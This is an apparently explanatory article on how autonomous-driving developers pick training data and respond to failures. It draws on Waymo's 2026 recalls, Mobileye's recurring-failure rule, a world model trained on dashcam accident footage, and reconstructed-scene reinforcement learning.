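The team added 16 classes, including dogs, scooters, shopping carts and boxes, to the 19 in Cityscapes. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was about 78% for the new classes and 80% for the original ones. Among the new classes, it ranged from 95% for trash cans to 61% for scooters and 55% for crutches. The figures for the new classes may be too high for unfamiliar roads, because both datasets of unknown objects consist of video sequences. The team divided the retrieved examples between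 training and testing, so very similar frames may have ended up in both.

Each new class adds about 1.3 million parameters, or 4% of the original network. Adding 16 classes separately makes the network about two thirds larger, so Shoeb and colleagues suggest training several classes together to save space. The method also needs enough stored examples of each object, and there may be too few for rare objects. The team plans to fill the gaps with generated images.

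## Robotaxi recalls of 2026: retrain on the failure or restrict the domain

A company that operates its own cars can train them to handle a new situation or stop sending them where they fail. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did both in four recalls filed between May and November 2026.

Waymo owns the recalled cars and changes their software and operating rules itself, so the cars did not have to go back to a workshop. It still had to write a report on each defect and its remedy for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. These reports are only a few pages long.

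| Recall | Vehicles | Incidents | Change to the software | Limit on where or when the cars drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | 1 | In development when filed | Kept off faster roads at times and places with a high flood risk |
| Freeway work zones, June | 3,871 | 13 | Rolled out from 16 June | Freeway driving restricted until 25 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | 11 | In development when filed | No freeways |
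| Police hand signals, November | 4,488 | 1 | Completed on 6 November | None reported |

### Flooded roads

On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going. Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet because of this one event.

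This was mainly a decision-making failure. A search for high-loss images might have missed it, because a network that correctly labels the water has a low loss on that image. Perception may also have contributed if the system could not judge the water's depth, but the report doesn't cover this.

Waymo first shrank the operational design domain (ODD). On the day of the event, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a fast road might flood. TTNews reports that Waymo also temporarily suspended its San Antonio service and said it was working on additional software safeguards. The recall report does not mention retraining.

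The report defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". Waymo therefore treats the limits on where a car may drive as part of the product. A car with the same perception network but tighter limits counts as having received the interim remedy.

### Freeway work zones

The June recall covered cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way.

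Waymo says that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it says that the system did not recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Misplaced priority is a failure of decision rather than recognition. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the recall, makes the same distinction and points out that very different faults can lead to the same outcome.

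An engineer choosing training images would need to know whether the fault was in the perception network or in the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. More labelled pictures of cones might help if the network missed the cones, but would change little if it found them and the planner steered between them to avoid a braking lorry.

The first version of NHTSA's report, dated 17 June, lists only planned software improvements and new operating procedures. The amended version of 2 July describes changes aimed at both faults. The new software is meant to recognise work zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned work zones and made more remote staff support available. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

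Waymo does not say whether it retrained anything. Better recognition of work zones could come from retraining on recordings of the 13 incidents or generated variations of them, or from a changed rule, such as treating a lane as closed after detecting two cones instead of five. The report contains no measurements from before or after the update for work zones or ordinary roads, so outsiders can't tell how well the remedy worked or whether it made anything else worse.

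If Waymo did retrain on the 13 incidents, they may have offered little variety. Twelve of them happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area, so they may represent only a few road layouts.

### Why closed lanes led to a second recall

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury.

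The last three are probably the cars that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described as entering a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions. Within a week, Waymo had stopped driving on freeways everywhere. The June remedy had evidently not been enough, and there are several possible reasons.

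The June software may have been too narrow. It dealt with construction zones, but a lane can also be closed after a crash, with cones and no construction equipment. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the November defect more broadly, as entering a closed freeway lane and continuing to drive in it. But the software's narrow scope can't explain everything, because the lanes that the three cars entered on 9 November were closed for construction, which the June remedy was meant to handle.

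The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covered the fifth and sixth. If most of the later incidents involved the sixth generation, the June software might have worked in the cars it was written for. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that both generations were involved but does not say how many cars of each.

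On 6 November, three days before the last incidents, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Wilkins calls this a software update, but the wording could also describe routing cars away from known closures, which can't help when a closure is missing from the operator's data. The November filing, as Wilkins quotes it, refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so this failure too may involve both recognition and decision-making.

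Another possibility is that the priorities are hard to balance. Giving more weight to cones may leave a car giving too little to something else, perhaps the lorry braking behind it. According to the Chinese commentary, researchers led by Feng Shuo at Tsinghua University, working with colleagues at the University of Michigan, found that safety training can make a driving model safer in some scenarios and less safe in others, which they call a seesaw effect. Too much caution can also lead to a recall. Cruise, another robotaxi company, recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles because they misjudged risks and braked hard unnecessarily.

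The press accounts of the November filing describe events from 1 October onward, more than three months after Waymo started returning to freeways, so they don't show whether the June remedy worked at first and then failed in new conditions, or never worked well.

Waymo's handling of school buses raises similar doubts about a software remedy. In September 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The car had reacted to the bus, so the fault seems to lie in its decision-making. Waymo updated its software that autumn. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the update had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal.

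### Police hand signals

The other November recall followed a single collision. A Waymo was obeying an officer directing traffic at an intersection when something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The car seems to have recognised the signal and then stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight. Adding individual images to a training set is a poor remedy. If a van hides the officer in an image, a detector that finds no officer is correct, and its loss is low. The signal to wait appears in the earlier frames, so a training example would have to be a sequence of frames.

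Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. In its public statement, Waymo said the recall will improve how the cars handle such intersections, but did not say what the update changed or whether it involved retraining.

### A boundary that moves

Waymo repeatedly removed freeway work zones from its domain and added them back in 2026. The company restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents, relaxed the restrictions, and imposed them again on 19 May. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and withdrew in November. The same picture of cones on a Bay Area freeway could therefore be inside the domain on 18 May and outside it the next day, with no change to the network.

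This weakens the argument for dropping training images because they are outside the current domain. An engineer who deleted the work-zone pictures in May would have needed them again in June. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, so the company has to improve how its cars handle closed lanes while those lanes are outside its domain. The argument is stronger for images of Chinese road signs if a manufacturer has no plans to sell cars in China.

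Restricting the domain can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a fleet makes 20 serious errors a month, 11 of them on freeways. If the operator stops driving on freeways, the count falls to nine, a drop of 55%, even though the network hasn't improved. To find out whether retraining has helped, the operator has to compare the old and new networks under the same conditions.

A limit is useful only if the operator can enforce it. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways with a map. Keeping them away from floods takes weather forecasts and knowledge of which roads are likely to flood, and a burst water main could still flood a road without warning. A rule against entering closed lanes is the hardest to enforce, because a car has to recognise a closed lane to obey it. This may be one reason Waymo stopped using freeways altogether instead of trying to avoid only the closed lanes.

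Withdrawing a service also has drawbacks. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. According to Rivers, the company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that also holds on freeways, the withdrawal may have pushed some passengers into more dangerous cars. But crash figures don't capture the risk from closed lanes. None of the 11 incidents in the autumn caused a crash, though a car that enters an active work zone endangers the workers there.

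### Mobileye's rule: train on failures that recur

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, proposed a rule in June 2026 for deciding which failures to train on. CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026), a Chinese trade-press version of the company's announcement, describes two tools. Meteor searches recorded driving for failures and their causes, and Genario generates variations of them. The announcement also points to companion essays by Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz on the mathematics of rare driving events and the methods behind the tools.

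Meteor looks for mistakes that the system makes repeatedly, such as missing partly hidden pedestrians. It ignores "black swans", events that are almost impossible to reproduce and that Mobileye considers useless for training. When Meteor finds a failure, it proposes a cause, writes a search query and retrieves similar scenes from millions of hours of recordings. If tests on those scenes confirm a systematic weakness, Meteor selects examples for training.

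In Mobileye's example, the system failed to detect a hazard on the road. The proposed cause is that the model gives too little priority to low, small or unclear objects, especially when they are far away or blend into the road surface. Once Meteor confirms a cause, Genario rebuilds the failure as a synthetic scene and varies the obstacle's shape, size and position, along with the road layout, light and weather. Mobileye says these scenes supplement real recordings.

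A single failure can have many explanations, and searching for similar scenes can help tell them apart. Suppose a network misses 2% of obstacles overall, and one of those it missed was a grey box. A search for small grey obstacles returns 200 scenes. If the network misses about four of them, grey boxes are no harder than other obstacles, and adding more to the training set would probably be a waste. If it misses 60, the team has found a real weakness and 60 examples of it. The search has to select scenes by their content, whether or not the network failed on them, because a search that returned only failures would appear to confirm every hypothesis.

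The same kind of test could help with Waymo's closed-lane failures. The team would retrieve freeway scenes with cones and check whether the network detected the cones. If it nearly always did, the planner would be the more likely cause, and the team could skip generating thousands of cone images.

The rule also helps teams focus limited effort where it is likely to matter. Mobileye argues that merely collecting more data and adding computing power brings diminishing returns, because most recordings show routine driving. A recurring failure gives a team many examples to train on and others to hold back for testing. After a one-off event, the team can train only on copies or variations of one recording, and it may never get a second real example to test the result.

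These are Mobileye's own descriptions of its products. The announcement gives no accuracy figures from before or after retraining, for either the targeted failures or ordinary driving. It also does not describe how Mobileye checks that the generated scenes are valid and still fit their labels, which other teams have found difficult.

### When one event is enough

The main objection to the rule is that it depends on how often a failure happens but not on how bad it is. A fault that happens 50 times a year and does one unit of harm each time causes 50 units of harm a year, while a fault that happens once in ten years and does 1,000 units of harm averages 100 a year. Two of Waymo's four recalls followed a single event, and in the flood case nobody was in the car.

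One event is also weak evidence of how often to expect another. If a fleet records one failure of a certain kind in a year, a standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number per year runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The failure could be very rare or could recur about every ten weeks. If the fleet grows fivefold and its cars drive under similar conditions, the expected number rises fivefold.

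Rare events can also add up. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of freak event, and a car encounters each kind once every 100 million kilometres on average. It would then encounter one of them every 100,000 kilometres. Training on any single kind would achieve almost nothing, but ignoring them all would leave a considerable risk. The car would need a general response, such as slowing down when it cannot interpret the scene.

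In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan thinks companies will have to solve such cases one by one, at least when they involve people improvising on the road. A good example is the California police manoeuvre in which one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back while someone clears debris or deals with a crash ahead. No sign announces the manoeuvre, but Hogan, who had never seen it before moving to California, slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

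The objection is weaker if Mobileye's rule applies only to training. An operator can restrict the domain after one severe event, as Waymo did within a day of the flood, and then search its recordings to find out whether the problem recurs. The restriction keeps people safe in the meantime and doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Restriction works less well for failures that can happen almost anywhere. An officer might direct traffic at any intersection, so an operator would have to stop driving altogether to rule out the hand-signal failure.

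Whether an event counts as recurring also depends on how broadly an engineer describes it. A Waymo may never again lose sight of an officer in exactly the way that led to the collision, but vehicles often block a car's view of people. A search for "a person giving instructions disappears behind an obstacle" might turn up hundreds of recordings. A search for only the same intersection and gesture would have made the collision look rare and unforeseeable.

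## Accident footage added to a driving world model

A company that searches its own recordings for failures will find few crashes, because drivers and safety operators usually brake in time. Mobileye generates the missing scenes, while a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used dashcam videos of other people's accidents. Their paper, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), is the strongest recent case for adding what a training distribution lacks, because it reports a large benefit and also measures the loss of performance in routine driving.

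The network is a world model, which takes the current camera image and a proposed path for the car and generates the camera images that would follow. A planner can use these predictions to compare several paths before choosing one.

### How safe recordings lead to safe predictions

Public driving datasets contain almost no collisions, and even the risky moments in them nearly always end well. Suppose 1,000 clips show a van pulling out in front of the car, and in 998 of them somebody brakes in time. A network that always predicts a safe ending is wrong on only two clips, so training barely penalises it. The Wisconsin team calls this survivorship bias, because the recordings mostly leave out the encounters that ended badly.

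Yan, Tang and colleagues had described the same fault a year earlier in *AD-R1* (2025) and called it "optimistic bias". When they gave a world model a path that led into a pedestrian, the pedestrian might vanish from the predicted scene, and if the path crossed a lawn, the grass might turn into asphalt.

The error matters most when a planner relies on the predictions. Suppose braking has a true value of 0.8 and squeezing past the van has a true value of 0.1, but the world model rates squeezing past at 0.9. The planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it squeezes past the van, which is dangerous. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, point out that such a planner tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. Correcting the overestimates requires examples of failure, which logs of competent driving rarely contain.

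### The training mixture

The Wisconsin team trained its "neutral" world model on 7,700 clips of routine city driving from nuScenes and on clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos filmed from inside cars. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 showed crashes and 1,745 showed uneventful driving before a crash. Each clip has 25 frames. Most clips showed a car driving straight or standing still, so the team repeated every clip of a turn five times. After that, 48.9% of the training samples came from nuScenes and 51.1% from MM-AU, with crashes making up 41% of all samples.

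The team also changed the loss. A van about to hit the car may fill only a small part of the picture, so an ordinary loss depends mostly on the background. The new loss gives every location a weight of 1 and adds a little more wherever there is another road user. By the paper's formula, each location in a road user counts about 4% more than the background if that road user fills 1% of the clip, and about 12% more if it fills 0.1%.

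### Predicting collisions that happened

The main test used 100 accident scenes from MM-AU's validation set. For each scene, the model made predictions starting about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. It received one image and the car's actual path, but nothing about how other road users would move. People watched each generated video without knowing which model had made it and recorded whether it showed a collision.

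The team used 50 collision-free clips from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes to count false collisions. The table compares the neutral model with Vista and GEM, two earlier world models.

| Share of generated videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident scenes, from 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Collision-free MM-AU clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Collision-free nuScenes clips | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

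Vista and GEM also predicted few collisions from the three earlier starting times. In nearly two thirds of the scenes that started half a second before impact, their predictions avoided the crash because either the car left its given path, often by slowing down, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. For one scene in which a van drove across the car's path and hit it, Vista's prediction made the van disappear, and GEM's stopped the car.

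Adding accident footage made results in routine driving slightly worse. The 8% is four clips out of 50, compared with one each for Vista and GEM, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The neutral model was comparable to or better than the others on both datasets by three standard measures of how closely generated videos resemble real ones.

Even a 1% false collision rate could be a problem on the road, where crashes are rare. If one clip in 10,000 leads to a crash, a model with that rate and the neutral model's 86% detection rate would predict more than 100 false collisions for every real one.

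The 86% also needs some caution. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second, too short a distance to stop in. The path given to the model, which consists of the car's position at four moments, may also have revealed the outcome. The first position is from about 0.8 seconds into the clip, so when the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four come after the crash and may show a car that has suddenly stopped. All three models received these positions, but the neutral model had trained on thousands of crash clips and could have learned to associate such a path with a collision.

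### Choosing between two paths

The tests of decision-making avoid this problem, because the proposed paths were not recordings of crashes. The world model generates a video for each path, and software scores the result with

*R* = *S* × (5*T* + 5*P* + 2*C*)/12

The safety factor *S* is 1 if nothing comes within half a metre of the car. Otherwise it is 0.5 × *t*/4, where *t* is the number of seconds until something does, so a conflict after two seconds gives 0.25. *T* is higher the longer the car keeps at least a metre of clearance. *P* rewards progress, or slowing down if the model predicts that carrying on as before would lead to a conflict. *C* rewards smooth driving.

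The team first used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that scores each path from 0 to 1. In each scene, one of two existing planners proposed a good path (scoring above 0.9) and the other a bad one (below 0.2). Choosing between them with Vista gave an average score of 0.637, and choosing with the neutral model gave 0.783. Perfect choices would have given 0.959. These averages suggest that the neutral model led to the better path in roughly four out of five scenes and Vista in about three out of five, compared with half by chance.

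The second test used images from a real van as somebody pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path. The team picked ten moments from each of six trials, two of which took place in snow. The right choice was to keep driving in the five moments before the dummy started to cross and to brake in the five afterwards.

| Correct choices | Vista | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy crossed (30 moments) | 100% | 90% |
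| After it started to cross (30 moments) | 30% | 100% |

In one example after the crossing began, the neutral model's predictions gave a score of 0.06 for driving on and 0.98 for braking. Vista's gave 0.75 and 0.59, so the selected action was to drive on. The neutral model's three mistakes were all unnecessary braking just before the dummy moved. Braking early is the less serious error, but the van was moving at only about 2 to 4 metres per second, so the test is weak evidence about higher speeds.

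### Why the accident clips were worth trying

The accident clips avoid several of the problems that make other failure cases risky to add. They are real footage, so they contain no vanishing pedestrians or merged figures. A world model is trained to predict the next frames the camera recorded, so nobody has to label what happened. The clips are OOD compared with ordinary driving data, but a van crossing the car's path is well inside the intended domain of almost any city car. However, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* describes filtering clips by video quality, length and missing annotations, not by road type or weather, so a manufacturer with a narrow ODD would have to sort the clips itself.

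The team also tested whether the network had learned to predict a crash from the look of dashcam footage, the same kind of shortcut as in the mammography study. This was the most obvious shortcut, because every crash clip came from MM-AU and crashes made up 80% of the MM-AU samples. The neutral model predicted collisions on 8% of the uneventful MM-AU clips, far less often than it would have if it had relied mainly on this shortcut.

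The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the accident footage. The team did not train a version of its model without that footage, and Vista and GEM differ from the neutral model in other ways. The team did train a version without the extra weight on road users, but compared it with the weighted version only on how well generated vehicles and pedestrians followed prescribed movements. It also reports results for only one proportion of accident footage. De Silva and colleagues found that the amount of outside data can determine whether it helps or harms, so a smaller share of crashes might have kept most of the benefit with fewer false collisions.

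Another weakness of the accident clips is that MM-AU doesn't record how the filming car moved. The nuScenes paths came from recorded vehicle positions, but the team estimated the MM-AU paths from the video, using software that infers the camera's properties, its motion and the distance to objects. They then smoothed the result. If an estimate is wrong, the images are paired with a path the car didn't take, and smoothing can make a sudden stop look gradual.

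Other teams create the missing failures instead. Yan and colleagues change the car's path in a safe recording until it hits something, then work out what the scene would look like from the new path. *ReSim*, by Yang, Chitta and colleagues, adds simulated driving by non-experts. Qu and colleagues have poor drivers fail in a simulator while an expert policy records what they should have done at each step, which accident footage cannot show. A simulator provides the car's exact path, and engineers can state the simulator's limits in advance, but those limits also restrict how realistic the crashes can be.

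### World Engine: further training in reconstructed scenes

In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues train the planner itself on dangerous scenes. They run an existing planner on recorded drives and pick out the scenes where its path hits something or leaves the road. They then rebuild each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many small coloured blobs that software can render from new viewpoints. A second model varies how the surrounding traffic moves, for example by giving a nearby car almost the same destination as the planner's car, so that the nearby car cuts in. They discard variations in which a vehicle leaves the road or a collision is unavoidable from the start.

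Reinforcement learning then trains the planner in these scenes, rewarding safe, smooth progress and penalising large departures from the original planner's behaviour. In the largest experiment, on Huawei's driver-assistance system, the team mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones.

The best-known result needs qualification. KE:SAI's *Talks*, which summarises a lecture by co-author Andreas Geiger, says that the method "reduces collisions by 45%". The project's web page also gives 45.5% as a general reduction in the collision rate. According to the paper, the figure applies only to collisions with cars cutting in, measured in 643 simulated cases chosen because they were rare and difficult. The other reductions were smaller:

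| Simulated cases | Type of collision | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | With the car cutting in | 45.5% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | At intersections | 24.1% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | With pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| 10,986 common cases | With moving objects | 13.2% |
| 10,986 common cases | With stationary objects | 20.0% |

The planner improved most on cut-ins, which the traffic model can produce on purpose. Among the rare cases, it improved least on those involving pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour the team says it does not yet reproduce well. Common cases improved too, so these figures show no sign of a trade-off. The team also drove about 200 km in Shanghai, where the new planner needed no intervention and the old one needed one. That is very weak evidence, since a planner that averages one intervention every 200 km would still complete such a drive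 without any about 37% of the time.

A smaller experiment on nuPlan, a public driving dataset, shows that the same rare scenes can help or harm a planner depending on how a team uses them. The experiment tested each planner on 288 rare scenes. A planner passed a scene if it went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training on | Score on common scenes | Rare scenes passed | Progress in rare scenes |
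|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Common recordings | 87.7 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare recordings | 88.5 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.6 | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive reconstructions | 88.5 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Interactive reconstructions with varied traffic | 89.0 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

With synthetic replays, the car passed almost as many rare scenes as with the full method. But its score on common scenes fell by three points and it made much less progress, which suggests that it avoided some collisions by driving too cautiously. The full method had neither problem. Further training on common recordings also raised the common-scene score, so part of the full method's gain there probably came from the extra training itself.

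Repeating the process for several rounds tended to make the behaviour of the small planner used on nuPlan unstable. Li and colleagues suspect that the planner was too small to learn new corrections without disturbing what it had already learned. The method also can't find types of danger missing from the recordings.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) also turns ordinary recordings into dangerous scenes and supplies a safe response for each. Training on these scenes and responses reduced one planner's collision rate in a simulated test from 52.7% to 28.2%, but had a different effect on a second planner.

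### What this means for a detector

These systems predict or plan, and none of the studies tests whether accident footage improves a pedestrian or vehicle detector. A detector may already find the van in every frame before the crash, so training on the clip may add little. Accident footage might still help it detect overturned cars or people lying in the road.

The neutral world model could also generate training images for a detector. It accepts boxes that prescribe where another road user should go, and those boxes could serve as labels. The Wisconsin team tested this control by redirecting vehicles and pedestrians in 158 nuScenes scenes. On average, vehicles shifted sideways 96% as far as prescribed and pedestrians 84%. Some boxes would therefore be slightly off, especially for pedestrians moved a long way, so a team would have to correct them first.
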